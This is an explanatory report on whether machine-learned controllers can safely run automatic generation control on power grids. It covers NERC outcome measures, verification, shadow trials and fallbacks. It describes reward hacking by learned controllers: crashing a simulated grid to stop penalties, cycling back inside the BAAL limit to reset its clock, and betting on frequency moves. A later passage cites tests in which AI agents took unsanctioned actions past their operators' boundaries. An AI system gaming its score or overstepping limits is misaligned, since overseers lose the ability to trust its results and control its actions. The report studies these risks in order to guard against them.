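Using machine learning to size reserves is still only a possibility. ERCOT calculates its need for reserves and similar services once a year, and it suggests that machine learning could forecast the need under stressed conditions. Such forecasts would affect how much capacity AGC has available, but not how AGC uses it. ERCOT also sees a future role for language models in interpreting grid data and suggesting actions to operators in an emergency.

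ERCOT matches frequency control with several reinforcement learning methods in a general table of possible uses in the power industry, but does not include frequency control in the list of its own potential projects. It says adoption has been slow partly because the models are hard to interpret. It also mentions incomplete data, limited staff experience and NERC's cybersecurity standards, which restrict the use of cloud computing.

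An international survey gives a similar picture. In late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRÉ, an association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators. CIGRÉ's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* then examines five uses, which its working group chose for their maturity and the industry's interest: renewable energy forecasting, assessment of grid security, alarm management and reporting, visual inspection of equipment, and congestion management. AGC is not among them. The survey is old by the standards of machine learning, but ERCOT's 2025 account does not suggest that learned frequency control has since become routine.

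Grid company staff in China have taken part in the research, including the East China work. *Safe dynamic optimization of automatic generation control via imitation-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has four authors from State Grid's Beijing company. *A novel automatic generation control method with hybrid sampling* tests a Q-learning controller on a model of the Hubei provincial grid. Grid companies' interest does not prove that they have deployed these controllers, and the East China and Hubei results come from recorded cases and simulations.

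None of these studies or operator accounts reports a learned controller running a balancing authority's AGC, in North America or in China. Shamseldein calls the use of deep reinforcement learning in control rooms "virtually non-existent". A complete count of learned controllers in service would be hard, because an authority could start using one without leaving any public record under BAL-001-2 or BAL-005-1.

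## What can outcome measures miss or wrongly reward in a learned controller?

Outcome measures such as CPS1 and the Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL) can miss brief failures, harm to transmission lines and machinery, and errors in the data used to calculate them. Most of these problems also arise with conventional AGC. Learned controllers are more likely than conventional ones to exploit gaps in a score, to fail in unfamiliar conditions, and to fail in several areas at once if those areas use the same design.

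### The case for judging results

An auditor can calculate CPS1 from ACE, frequency and the Frequency Bias Setting, B, whether a proportional-integral rule, a neural network or a person chose the set points. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI as a whole is too varied for uniform performance tests, but they make an exception for AI with a narrow, well-defined task. Regulators could reasonably require an AI-assisted braking system, for example, to pass the same test as any other brakes. AGC is also a narrow, well-defined task.

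The auditor also needs no access to the model, whose code and training data a vendor may refuse to disclose.

Outcome measures also cover retrained versions of a controller, which can differ a great deal, as Shamseldein's retrained networks did. If an authority retrained a network every night, design approval would require someone to review 365 versions a year or let most of them go unreviewed. CPS1 includes each version from its first valid minute.

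With outcome measures, a regulator learns of a fault only after it has affected the grid. How much that matters depends on what the regulator can measure, how soon, and how serious a failure could be.

### When performance standards work

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies. Many participants agreed that performance standards work well when regulators can measure and verify actual results, as they can with a monitor that runs continuously in a smokestack. The standards are harder to apply to rare catastrophes, because regulators must rely on predictions. A design standard might be better where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well.

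These conditions rest more on expert judgement than on data. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none. More than a decade later, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) still described the reasons for using performance standards as largely theoretical.

AGC meets the first condition unusually well, because control centres measure its results every few seconds, all year. Most failures are also tolerable, since a 50 MW error lasting a few minutes does little harm in a large Interconnection.

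Large disturbances are rare, so a year of data from ordinary minutes is little evidence of how a controller would handle one. A wrong response could contribute to load shedding or a blackout. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, part of a study of high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling, similarly warns that data on near misses may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to support an enforceable outcome rule.

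The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* also distinguishes rules aimed at one cause of a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. CPS1 and the BAAL are the first kind, because they target imbalance, which is only one possible cause of a blackout. A controller could meet both standards and still put the grid at risk by overloading a line.

### Engines that passed the test

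A company can meet a performance test while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 vehicles in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

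Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes engines that met the limits at the speeds and torques of the official test, then switched to a dirtier, more fuel-efficient mode on long highway drives. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* points out that laboratory tests made this easier because their conditions were predictable.

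CPS1 and the BAAL are much harder to cheat in this way because they score live operation during nearly every minute of the year, so a controller cannot pass by performing well only during a test.

BAL-003 is more exposed, because it stops measuring 52 seconds after a disturbance and uses a median that can hide occasional failures.

A trial period before an authority adopted a new controller would also be a predictable test. If conditions during the trial resembled the training data, the network could do misleadingly well even without detecting that it was on trial.

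### How a bad hour disappears into a good year

An authority with an average CPS1 of 150 percent has an average CF, the ratio in the CPS1 formula, of 0.5. It fails only if CF averages more than 1 over the year. If one hour out of 8,760 had to do all the damage, its CF would have to exceed

8,760 × 1 − 8,759 × 0.5 = 4,380.5.

For the eastern authority from earlier sections, with a B of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, and a frequency error of 0.05 Hz throughout that hour, this means an ACE of

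4,380.5 × 0.000324 × 1,000 ÷ 0.05 = about 28,400 MW.

No authority of that size could produce such an error. The minimum bias setting in the East appears to be about 0.8 percent of peak demand, so this authority's peak would be at most about 12,500 MW. It could lose all its power plants for an hour at peak demand and still pass CPS1 for the year.

The table shows how long smaller errors would have to last before the authority failed, if it averaged 150 percent the rest of the time.

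| ACE (MW) | Frequency error (Hz) | Low ACE limit (MW) | Hours needed to fail CPS1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | −292 | About 1,700 |
| −300 | −0.02 | −146 | About 243 |
| −1,000 | −0.05 | −58 | About 28 |
| −28,400 | −0.05 | −58 | 1 |

The other standards cover much of this objection. In the last three rows, the authority would violate the BAAL requirement after 30 minutes, and BAL-002 sets a 15-minute deadline for recovery from most sudden losses of supply. The standards still miss failures that last less than half an hour or are small enough to stay inside the BAAL. All of this applies equally to conventional AGC.

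The slow average is a bigger problem when the controller keeps changing. Suppose an authority replaces a controller that averages 150 percent with a network that averages 50 percent. The annual score would take six months to fall to the pass mark. If the authority retrained the network every night, it would have used about 180 versions by then, and the score would not show which ones performed badly. The authority could find out by averaging the minute factors separately for each version, since it already has the data, but NERC does not require this.

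### Thirty minutes out, one minute in

NERC limits only consecutive minutes outside the BAAL, so a controller can reset the count by returning briefly. At 59.98 Hz, the eastern authority's limit is a shortage of about 146 MW. A controller could hold a shortage of 150 MW for 30 minutes, reduce it to 140 MW for one minute, and repeat. It would be outside the limit 97 percent of the time without violating the requirement.

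CPS1 would penalise this pattern heavily, scoring it at about −724 percent while it lasted. An authority that averaged 150 percent the rest of the time could still keep it up for about 500 hours a year, or three weeks, before failing CPS1.

In practice, frequency would not stay at 59.98 Hz for so long, and operators would notice that the area was always close to its limit. In the West, WECC already tracks runs of more than 20 minutes outside the BAAL, so repeated 30-minute runs would show up in its statistics.

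An engineer would have to deliberately program a conventional controller to do this, but a learned controller could arrive at the pattern through its reward without the designer intending it. Suppose the reward includes a small penalty for every megawatt the controller moves a plant and a large penalty for reaching a 31st consecutive minute outside the limit. The behaviour with the smallest total penalty is then to come back inside the limit for one minute in every 31, by as few megawatts as possible. A penalty for every minute outside the limit would remove this particular incentive.

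### Costs that the score leaves out

A regulator that measures one result may get it at the expense of another. Coglianese calls this tunnel vision in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. His example is an early US standard for child-resistant containers. Manufacturers met it with containers that adults also struggled to open, and some adults left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers.

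CPS1 and the BAAL don't account for where power is produced. Two plants in the same area that each add 50 MW improve ACE equally, even if one of them feeds a line that is almost full. Training a network only on ACE would not teach it to prefer the other plant. Larger ACE can also load lines in neighbouring areas, as it did at times in the Western trial.

Separate standards require operators to keep flows within system operating limits, whatever AGC does. Designers can also put those limits into the reward. Shamseldein's penalty for line flows is zero up to a line's limit and rises with each megawatt above it, so a controller that saved money by using the line fully could learn to run it at 99 percent of its limit. That would leave little spare capacity if another line failed. In operation, he relies on the safety layer to enforce the limits.

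The scores contain no term for wear, and because both use one-minute averages, movements that cancel within a minute barely affect them. Suppose a controller switches a battery between 5 MW above and 5 MW below its proper output every four seconds. The battery's output moves by a total of 9,000 MW over an hour, but the area's scores hardly change. Authorities still have reason to avoid this, since someone has to pay for the damage. Several of the learned designs described earlier penalise movement for the same reason.

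Neighbours' costs are a harder problem because the authority may gain by imposing them. Suppose that each day the eastern authority runs 50 MW short for four hours when power costs $200 per MWh, then returns the energy over four hours when it costs $20. If it can repay its neighbours in energy rather than money, it gains $36,000 a day. A 50 MW error stays inside its BAAL unless frequency passes a trigger limit, and CPS1 would not change on average if frequency was high as often as low during those hours.

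A human operator could do this too, but when FERC dealt with Powerex's complaint about leaning on the grid, it asked for evidence of deliberate misconduct. A controller trained to reduce both ACE and cost could learn to borrow power when it is expensive without anyone deciding that it should. An investigator would then find the pattern in the data but no intent behind it. Rules against leaning on the grid would work better for learned controllers if they depended only on the pattern.

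### When a shortage looks balanced

Every outcome measure depends on its data. In January 2019, a measurement fault caused a German control area to run short of power for most of two days while its own control system showed it in balance. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), the investigation report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, traces the fault to the failure of a telecommunication line between an Austrian and a German substation at 13:25 on 9 January.

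The controller of TenneT Germany, a grid operator, received readings from four tie lines over a data line. When the data line failed, the readings stayed at their last total, an export of 723 MW to Austria. German wind power then fell from 34 GW to as little as 4 GW, and the true flow reversed until Germany was importing up to 330 MW on those tie lines. The controller still counted 723 MW of exports, an error that reached about 1,000 MW, so it calculated a surplus that did not exist and cut generation.

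The system had a backup value for each reading, but it made the backup by copying the first value, so the two matched when staff compared them on the afternoon of 10 January. That night, TenneT's staff telephoned the neighbouring operators to compare tie-line flows. Those matched as well, because the figures TenneT read out came from other, working meters. The next morning, staff compared the controller's inputs with the flows calculated elsewhere in their system and found the fault, which had lasted 44 hours.

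Frequency averaged 0.03 Hz below the normal 50 Hz during that time. On the evening of 10 January it fell to 49.808 Hz, when the hidden shortage coincided with the large changes in generation that follow hourly trading schedules. This was the largest deviation in continental Europe since 2006, and about 1,700 MW of French industrial load disconnected automatically under contract.

ENTSO-E blames the measurement fault for a sustained deviation of up to 0.06 Hz. But by its rule of thumb, frequency in continental Europe falls about 1 Hz for every 27,000 MW of shortage, so an error of 1,000 MW explains only about 0.037 Hz. Smaller imbalances elsewhere probably contributed, including a persistent shortage in the Balkans that ENTSO-E also describes.

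NERC's tests would not have detected this either. If a frozen meter hid a 100 MW shortage from the eastern authority while frequency was 59.98 Hz, the authority would report an ACE of zero and score 200 percent, although its true score would be about −417 percent.

BAL-005-1's rule that neighbours share a source for each tie line offers some protection against a faulty reading. In 2019 the Austrian operator used a different, correct source, so nothing offset the German error. If both had used the frozen reading, Austria would have appeared short by the same amount that Germany appeared to have in surplus. With enough reserve, Austria's controller would have raised output and frequency would have held, but the extra power would have flowed into Germany unscheduled.

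A common source would also have removed an important clue. The coordinating operators suspected bad data because the sum of everyone's ACE was positive while frequency was low, which is impossible with correct readings. If everyone had shared the same frozen reading, the sum would have looked right, and authorities would have had to depend on the hourly comparison with separate energy meters, which BAL-005-1 also calls for.

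European operators have since adopted methods to detect frozen readings in their controllers, test data quality, and compare data between operators, according to a later ENTSO-E report.

The German controller was conventional, so this weakness is not specific to machine learning. A learned controller that received hundreds of readings might do better, by detecting that four of them no longer agreed with the rest. But it could do worse if its training records contained a frozen reading that nobody had noticed, because it could keep making the resulting mistake after the meter was repaired.

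### Learning to exploit the score

Training searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour the designer did not foresee. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), which concerns controllers that reconfigure a grid's connections, warns of an extreme case. If the reward is negative at most steps, a controller might learn to crash the simulated grid early, because ending the run stops the penalties.

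Suppose a controller loses 2 points at every step of a 100-step run. It finishes with −200 if it keeps the grid working to the end, but with −10 if it causes a collapse that ends the run at step 5. Even with an extra penalty of 50 points for the collapse, its total would be −60, which is still better than −200. The penalty would have to exceed 190 points to make the collapse score worse. The paper's solution is a reward that is positive at most steps and has an upper limit.

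The same danger applies to the previous section's ACE-based reward if the simulator stops when frequency collapses, because that reward is never above zero. A CPS1-based reward is safer in this respect because it is usually positive, but it has a different loophole, since a controller can gain reward by guessing which way frequency will move.

Suppose a network learns that frequency is usually 0.02 Hz high at a certain time of night, and keeps the eastern authority 50 MW short at that time. A minute scores 509 percent when the prediction is right and −109 percent when frequency is 0.02 Hz low instead. If the prediction is right 60 percent of the time, the average score is 262 percent, while an authority that held ACE at zero would score 200 percent. The higher score is partly deserved, because the network does help frequency on average. But it worsens the frequency error in four minutes out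 of ten, and those minutes are likely to include ones on unusual nights, when an operator would most want the network to be careful.

Shamseldein's network learns only from existing records, so it has few opportunities to discover ways to exploit a measure. But if those records were labelled with CPS1 scores, a shortage would look like a good decision whenever the neighbours happened to have pushed frequency up, and the network could learn from these coincidences to run short.

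BAL-001-2 skips minutes with too few valid readings. If engineers built the same rule into the reward, nothing the controller did in those minutes would affect its total reward, so it would learn nothing about how to behave when telemetry fails.

Evidence of this in frequency control is limited so far. The 2025 paper gives a design warning but no measured result. The closest measured example is the controller that Zhang and colleagues trained only on CPS1, which performed poorly on BAAL. Doing poorly on an unrewarded goal is a milder failure than exploiting a loophole. The tests described earlier could not have revealed much gaming of CPS1's 12-month average or BAAL's 30-minute clock.

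Even so, this weakness is worse for learned controllers. An engineer who tunes a conventional loop to maximise CPS1 can adjust only two gains and a filter constant, which allow few unexpected strategies, whereas a network with thousands of parameters can represent a different control strategy for each hour of the day.

### Large computing loads

A good record also loses value when the grid changes. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe gave the example of a building whose fire-suppression equipment, though unaltered, can become inadequate when the building's use changes.

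Data centres are changing the demand that AGC has to follow. NERC warned in 2025 that they are sensitive to voltage, that their power use changes quickly and often unpredictably, and that developers can build them faster than the power plants and lines they need. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that data centres cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW twice in 2025, and by more than 100 MW many times.

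If 1,000 MW of demand suddenly disappeared from the eastern authority's area, its ACE would jump to about +1,000 MW. Frequency would rise by about 0.021 Hz if the Interconnection responded as strongly as its bias settings imply. At that frequency, the authority's limit is a surplus of 137 MW, and it would have 30 minutes to remove most of the excess. BAL-002's 15-minute deadline would not apply, because it covers sudden losses of supply. A surplus lasting 15 minutes would lower the annual CPS1 score by only about 0.2 percentage points, so an authority could handle several such events badly each year with little effect on its score.

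A conventional controller may also perform badly, particularly if engineers tuned it for slower changes, but its behaviour is easier to predict. A proportional-integral rule responds 20 times as strongly to an error of 1,000 MW as to one of 50 MW, until the plants reach their limits. Nothing guarantees that a network trained only on errors of up to 200 MW will scale its response in the same way for larger ones. Shamseldein's network gives some indication of the danger, because it was nearly useless once he restored the simulated grid's original inertia.

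Other rules may reduce the problem. NERC has proposed a new category of regulated company, the "Computational Load Entity", and mandatory standards for it. Operators can also take over by hand, but they would have to notice the problem quickly, because a sudden loss of demand develops in seconds and they can't rely on the annual score to detect it.

### Many copies of one controller

A mistake that is harmless in one area can be dangerous if many areas make it at once. NERC has seen this with the inverters that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. Some unexpectedly reduce their output after a disturbance that older generators would have kept running through, and NERC describes these reductions as sudden and often widespread.

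Learned controllers could fail in a similar way if many authorities bought the same network, or networks trained on the same data. Suppose a weather pattern causes such a controller to leave an area short by 100 MW for every 1,000 MW per hertz of bias. The table compares one authority with a bias of 1,000 MW per hertz to a group that holds half of the Eastern Interconnection's total bias. It assumes frequency was on schedule beforehand and the Interconnection's true response matches its bias settings.

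| | One authority | Half of the East |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortage (MW) | 100 | 2,357 |
| Fall in frequency (Hz) | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| Low ACE limit for each 1,000 MW per hertz of bias (MW) | −1,375 | −58 |
| CPS1 for the minute | 135 percent | −1,343 percent |

The controller behaves identically in both cases, but one authority on its own would see a passing score and an ACE far inside its limit. A successful trial in one area is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the whole Interconnection adopted the same design.

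The BAAL provides some protection because it tightens as frequency falls. In the second case, every authority in the group would be outside its limit within the same minute, and all their operators would see it. But each would still have 30 minutes to respond, and all would be looking for spare capacity at once. Frequency would be only 0.004 Hz above the lower trigger limit when the next large plant failed.

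Neural networks trained on the same data could share a weakness that appears only in conditions missing from that data. Every balancing authority using them could have years of good scores before any of them discovered it. Conventional AGC systems from the same vendor can also share a software fault, but engineers tune them separately for each area and can calculate how a given set of gains will respond to an error of any size.

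## What can be checked before a learned controller is put in charge?

Before relying on a learned controller for automatic generation control (AGC), a balancing authority can read the controller's logic, prove that the controller has certain properties, test its behaviour, or limit what it is allowed to do. Reading and proof work well for small networks and for networks designed to make proof easier. For large general-purpose networks, the balancing authority has to depend mostly on tests and limits.

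### Reading the logic

A conventional controller is easy to analyze because a few numbers determine what it does. One example is the textbook proportional-integral rule described earlier, with gains of 0.4 and 0.01 per second. If plants responded at once and there were no filter, the proportional part would immediately cut a 40 MW shortage to about 29 MW. The integral part would then remove 63 percent of the remaining error every 140 seconds ((1 + 0.4) ÷ 0.01). A 400 MW shortage would follow the same curve at ten times the size. Slow plants and the filter complicate the calculation, but engineers have standard ways to include them. The check takes little work, and it fails mainly when the plants or the software differ from what the engineer assumed.

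The weights of a neural network are also just numbers, and an engineer can make sense of them if there are very few. Here is a network with two neurons:

correction = 0.6 × max(0, shortage) − 0.8 × max(0, shortage − 100)

Suppose engineers train it only on shortages of up to 100 MW. The second term is zero throughout, so training never adjusts the weight of −0.8, which is left over from the random numbers the network started with. The network then behaves as follows:

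| Shortage (MW) | Correction (MW) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 60 |
| 200 | 40 |
| 400 | 0 |
| 500 | −20 |

The controller responds sensibly to every shortage it trained on, but it does nothing about a 400 MW shortage and cuts generation during a 500 MW shortage. An engineer could find this fault by plotting the formula, but the network that Shamseldein trained has about 700 inputs, which is too many to plot.

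Interpretability research tries to explain what larger networks compute. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic traced some of the internal steps a language model took to produce its answers, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Such explanations can help engineers find a fault, but they cover particular decisions, and an authority needs to know what the controller will do in conditions it has not yet met. Engineers can also train a small decision tree to imitate a network and read the tree instead. What they learn from the tree applies to the network only where the two agree, which is least certain in unusual conditions.

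### Proving properties of a trained network

In formal verification, an engineer states a property, and software either proves that the network has it for every input in a given range or looks for an input that breaks it. No one has to understand how the network works. For the two-neuron network, the property might be "for any shortage from 0 to 500 MW, the correction is never negative". The network's output follows one straight line up to 100 MW and another above it, so the software only has to check the ends of each line. The correction runs from 0 to 60 MW on the first line and from 60 to −20 MW on the second, so the property fails for shortages above 400 MW.

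The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Most cannot occur, and good software rules out huge numbers of them at once. In 2017 researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Some proofs took hours. Newer tools check most of the same properties in seconds, and verification competitions have included image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. But checks on networks of that size are usually narrow, such as whether a tiny change to one picture can change its label.

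A controller is harder to check because its output changes its next input. The software has to follow every possible state of the grid forward in time, and its estimate of those states tends to widen at each step. ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for this task, has mostly used systems with a dozen or fewer state variables. A model of a balancing authority with 50 plants has more than 100, even if it includes only each plant's output and set point.

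Verification also requires someone to choose the property to check. The rule "never order a cut in generation while the area is short" may be too strict, because a controller may have good reason to break it when frequency is high or a line is overloaded. A proof about one set of weights also does not cover the weights that the next round of training produces.

### A controller that is stable by construction

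Engineers can avoid some of this work by building a network that cannot have a particular fault. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) did this for primary control, using a network that sets the output of a battery or solar inverter from the frequency error at the inverter's location. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to secondary control, the layer that includes AGC. The controller at each location adds up the local frequency error over time, as the integral part of a conventional controller does, and a network uses the total to set power output.

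Both designs restrict the network to a monotone curve, on which a larger error never produces a smaller response. The curve must also pass through zero, so that zero error produces zero response. The two-neuron network breaks the first rule because its curve slopes down beyond 100 MW. Its slope is the sum of its active weights, which is 0.6 up to 100 MW and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 beyond that.

A simple substitution prevents this. Instead of training the weights directly, Jiang and colleagues train two other numbers, here called a and b, and calculate the weights from them:

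first weight = a²

second weight = b² − a²

The slopes are then a² and b², which cannot be negative whatever values training produces. A slope could still in principle be exactly zero, which the theorem for secondary control does not allow, but engineers could prevent this by adding a small constant. If b² were 0.2, the second weight would be −0.4 and the network would order 120 MW instead of nothing for a 400 MW shortage.

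The networks that Jiang and colleagues trained have 40 neurons and 78 trainable numbers at each location. Each network has a single input, so an engineer could plot its whole behaviour as one curve.

### Why a monotone curve keeps the grid stable

The proofs rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. It is zero when the system is at rest at the right point, positive everywhere else, and never increases. A simplified grid with one generator shows how the argument works for secondary control:

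m × (rate of change of ω) = p + u(s) − α × ω

rate of change of s = −c × ω

Here ω is the frequency error, m is the generator's inertia, and p is the power imbalance, which is negative for a shortage. u(s) is the network's output, and s is the accumulated error. The term with α is damping, the natural tendency of loads and machines to oppose a change in frequency, and c is a positive constant.

The system can rest only where ω is zero and the network's output exactly cancels the imbalance. Call the accumulated error at that point s*, so that u(s*) = −p. Now define

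E = ½ × c × m × ω² + the area between the curve u and the level u(s*) from s* to s.

The first part of E is never negative. The second part is positive on both sides of s* because the curve rises. To the right of s*, the curve is above u(s*), so the area between them is positive. To the left, the curve is below u(s*), but the area is measured from right to left, which reverses its sign and makes it positive too.

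As the system moves, the first part of E changes at a rate of c × ω × (p + u(s) − α × ω) and the second at −c × ω × (u(s) − u(s*)). Since p equals −u(s*), almost everything cancels, which leaves

rate of change of E = −c × α × ω².

E therefore falls whenever frequency is off schedule. If ω passes through zero while s is still wrong, the network's output doesn't match the imbalance, so frequency moves off schedule and E falls again. This means the system can settle only at the scheduled frequency.

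If the curve turned down, the argument would fail. Suppose a network of the same shape as the two-neuron example converted accumulated error into power. Its output would peak at 60 MW. Beyond that peak, a growing error would produce less power, which would lower frequency and make the error grow faster, and the grid might fail.

The full proof covers a network of many generators and loads. Jiang and colleagues add a term to E for the energy stored in the angles between locations, which is somewhat like the energy in stretched springs. Their controllers also exchange information about cost, so that the grid settles at the cheapest division of output. Their test model, based on the New England grid, has 39 connection points and nearly 90 state variables, far more than the usual benchmarks for closed-loop verification. The proof applies to a grid of any size because it depends only on the shape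 of each curve and on assumptions about the physics.

For primary control, Cui and colleagues prove that frequency settles quickly at a single value, though not necessarily at 60 Hz. Like a governor, their controller responds only while an error remains. They assume that AGC separately brings supply and demand back into balance.

### What the simulations add

Cui and colleagues also trained a network without the monotone restriction. Both networks' training scores levelled off, which engineers usually take as a sign that training has worked. In a later simulation, the restricted network kept the grid stable, while the unrestricted one caused very large swings. Each training run had covered only two seconds, with starting frequency errors of up to 0.1 Hz, and a limited number of runs can easily miss an instability. The comparison used a more detailed model of generators and inverters than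 the proof did, so it provides some evidence that the restricted design tolerates moderate differences between the proof's model and real equipment.

Jiang and colleagues tested the secondary controller more simply, by increasing demand by 300 MW at each of three locations. The controller reduced the maximum drop in frequency, returned frequency to its normal value, and reached the cheapest division of output. But they compared it with a grid that had no added control, so the test doesn't show an advantage over conventional AGC. They leave for future work whether the controller is robust to effects missing from the model.

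### What the theorems leave out

Both proofs assume that transmission lines lose no energy, that voltages stay constant, and that the voltage angles at the two ends of every line differ by less than 90 degrees. These simplifications are common in research on frequency control and reasonable for small disturbances on a strong grid. They are much less reliable in a major disturbance, when voltages may sag and angle differences may grow.

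The proofs in both papers cover only disturbances with too little energy to push any angle past 90 degrees. A generator that starts within the angle limit but with a large enough frequency error can swing past 90 degrees before damping slows it, and the energy argument no longer applies there. Both papers therefore overstate their results when they say the grid will recover from any starting point within the limit.

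Neither model includes delay. The simulation of the secondary controller updates the network every half millisecond, or 8,000 times in one four-second AGC cycle. A simplified control loop that would remove 63 percent of an error every two seconds with instant measurements becomes unstable if they arrive more than about 3.1 seconds late. It then overshoots by more each time, even though its curve is still monotone. For real AGC, an engineer would also have to limit the curve's steepness, based on the slowest telemetry and plants.

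The two theorems treat output limits differently. Cui and colleagues build the limits into the network, and their proof allows the curve to go flat once an inverter reaches its maximum. The secondary theorem requires a curve that keeps rising, so it does not cover a plant at full output. The accumulated error would keep growing there, and the controller would hold output up for too long after the shortage ended. Conventional AGC can have the same problem, and engineers deal with it by stopping the error from accumulating at the limit.

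A stability proof does not protect against wrong data. If the frequency meter in the one-generator example read 0.01 Hz too high, the controller would still be stable, but it would settle at 59.99 Hz instead of 60 Hz.

The secondary controller also has a different purpose from AGC. It has no area control error (ACE) or interchange schedule, so all locations share a shortage according to cost, wherever it began. In the Eastern Interconnection, one balancing authority's plants would permanently cover another's imbalance. The design would fit Texas or Quebec better, since each has a single balancing authority. Even there, all plants' cost curves would need the same basic shape, which is unlikely for a mix of gas, hydroelectric and battery plants.

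A balancing authority also needs more than stability from a controller. A controller that took three hours to correct each error could be stable and still violate the Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL).

### Replaying the past and simulating faults

Behavioural tests work on any controller, including one whose vendor keeps its design secret. The simplest is to replay past disturbances, but the recorded ACE readings have to be corrected first because they already reflect what the old controller did. Suppose the record shows an ACE of −40 MW after AGC had raised output by 30 MW. Without AGC, ACE would have been −70 MW. If the new controller raises output by 50 MW in the replay, its next ACE reading should be −20 MW.

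This calculation needs a record of what each plant delivered and a model of how quickly it would have followed different instructions. In the East, an authority can reuse the recorded frequency, since an extra 20 MW would change it by only about 0.0004 Hz. In Texas and Quebec, AGC's actions move frequency noticeably, so the calculation also needs a frequency model.

Simulated faults can test the controller on events that the records lack. Drawing on earlier cases, engineers could freeze four tie-line readings for two days (as happened in Germany in 2019), remove 1,000 MW of data-centre demand in a few seconds, and invalidate the frequency data for a minute while the area is outside its BAAL. They should also change the conditions the controller was trained in. One such test is enough to expose a weakness like the one Shamseldein found when he changed the simulated grid's inertia.

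The number of tests limits what an authority can conclude from them. If a controller passes N independent tests without a failure, the authority can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ N. For 22 tests, the number Shamseldein ran, the exact limit is about 13 percent. For the 20,000 cases in the East China study, in which every version of the controller solved the frequency problem, it is about 0.015 percent. Both figures assume that future events will resemble the test cases, and a change in the grid can suddenly make that assumption false.

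### Running beside the existing AGC

In a shadow trial, the new controller receives live telemetry and calculates set points, but the existing AGC still controls the plants. This exposes the new controller to late, noisy and missing readings without risk to the grid. The trial requires little beyond computing time and staff to study the results.

Shadow running cannot show what would happen if the plants followed the new controller's orders. Suppose the shadow controller calls for 20 MW more than the existing AGC has ordered. The plants don't carry out that order, so the shortage remains, and a controller with an integral term or other memory will call for still more at the next scan. After an hour its proposals may be absurd, even though it might have worked well in real operation. Engineers can reduce this problem by resetting the controller's memory at each scan to match what the plants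 actually did, and judging one decision at a time.

A trial also has to last long enough to include some difficult events. At NERC's target of 20 to 30 frequency events a year for BAL-003, a three-month trial would include only five to eight, perhaps none of them in the authority's own area.

Other AI tools can go through an advisory stage, in which operators decide whether to follow each suggestion. ERCOT, for example, describes real-time machine learning as a source of recommendations that help operators decide faster. An advisory stage doesn't suit AGC well, because a controller with a four-second cycle makes 900 decisions an hour, and operators can't approve each one, though they can supervise the controller.

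### Limiting what the network can do

An authority can give a learned controller a small share of control and increase that share in stages. One way is to keep the proportional-integral rule as the main controller and let the learned controller add or subtract a limited number of megawatts. The table shows the worst effect of different limits for the eastern authority from earlier sections, which has a Frequency Bias Setting of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz. It assumes that ACE would otherwise be zero and that the learned controller applies the full limit in the harmful direction.

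| Network's allowance (MW) | Reduction in CPS1 for a minute with a 0.02 Hz error (percentage points) | Frequency error at which the allowance alone reaches the BAAL (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 309 | 0.058 |
| 146 | 901 | 0.020 |

With an allowance of 10 MW, even a network that always made the wrong choice could hardly cause a violation by itself. The conventional rule would also gradually cancel any steady error the network introduced. The small allowance also means the authority learns less from this stage, because a network that can move only 10 MW never has to deal with a 500 MW loss.

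The authority would need to limit both the size of the network's output and how fast it can change. A limit on size alone would still allow rapid swings, which could wear out plants while the area's scores stayed high.

Such limits are easier to enforce on an AGC network than on a general-purpose AI agent. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's September 2026 article, *AI Change Management for Utilities*, describes recent cases in which AI agents got past boundaries their operators had relied on. In one set of cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. An AGC network outputs only a number of megawatts, so it has no comparable way around a limit that separate software applies to that number.

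### Returning to conventional AGC

The authority should also be able to return to its old controller at any moment, so the conventional software has to keep running in the background and track the network's commands. Suppose the network has brought ACE to zero by raising output by 60 MW, but the conventional controller's accumulated error is zero. If that controller took over at that point, its correction would be zero, so it would withdraw the whole 60 MW and cause a shortage. If it had been tracking the network, it would start from 60 MW and the plants' instructions would not change.

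Software can switch to the fallback when data are missing, when conditions leave the range engineers tested, or when ACE has been outside the BAAL for, say, ten minutes, which would leave 20 minutes before a violation. The fallback helps only if it doesn't share the fault. In the German case, a second controller that read the same frozen value would have made the same mistake.

NERC took a similar precaution in its eastern trial of the ACE limit by requiring participants to show they could go back to the old rule. NERC was testing a new measure, not a new controller, but an authority could adopt the trial's entry conditions for a learned AGC without any change to the standards.

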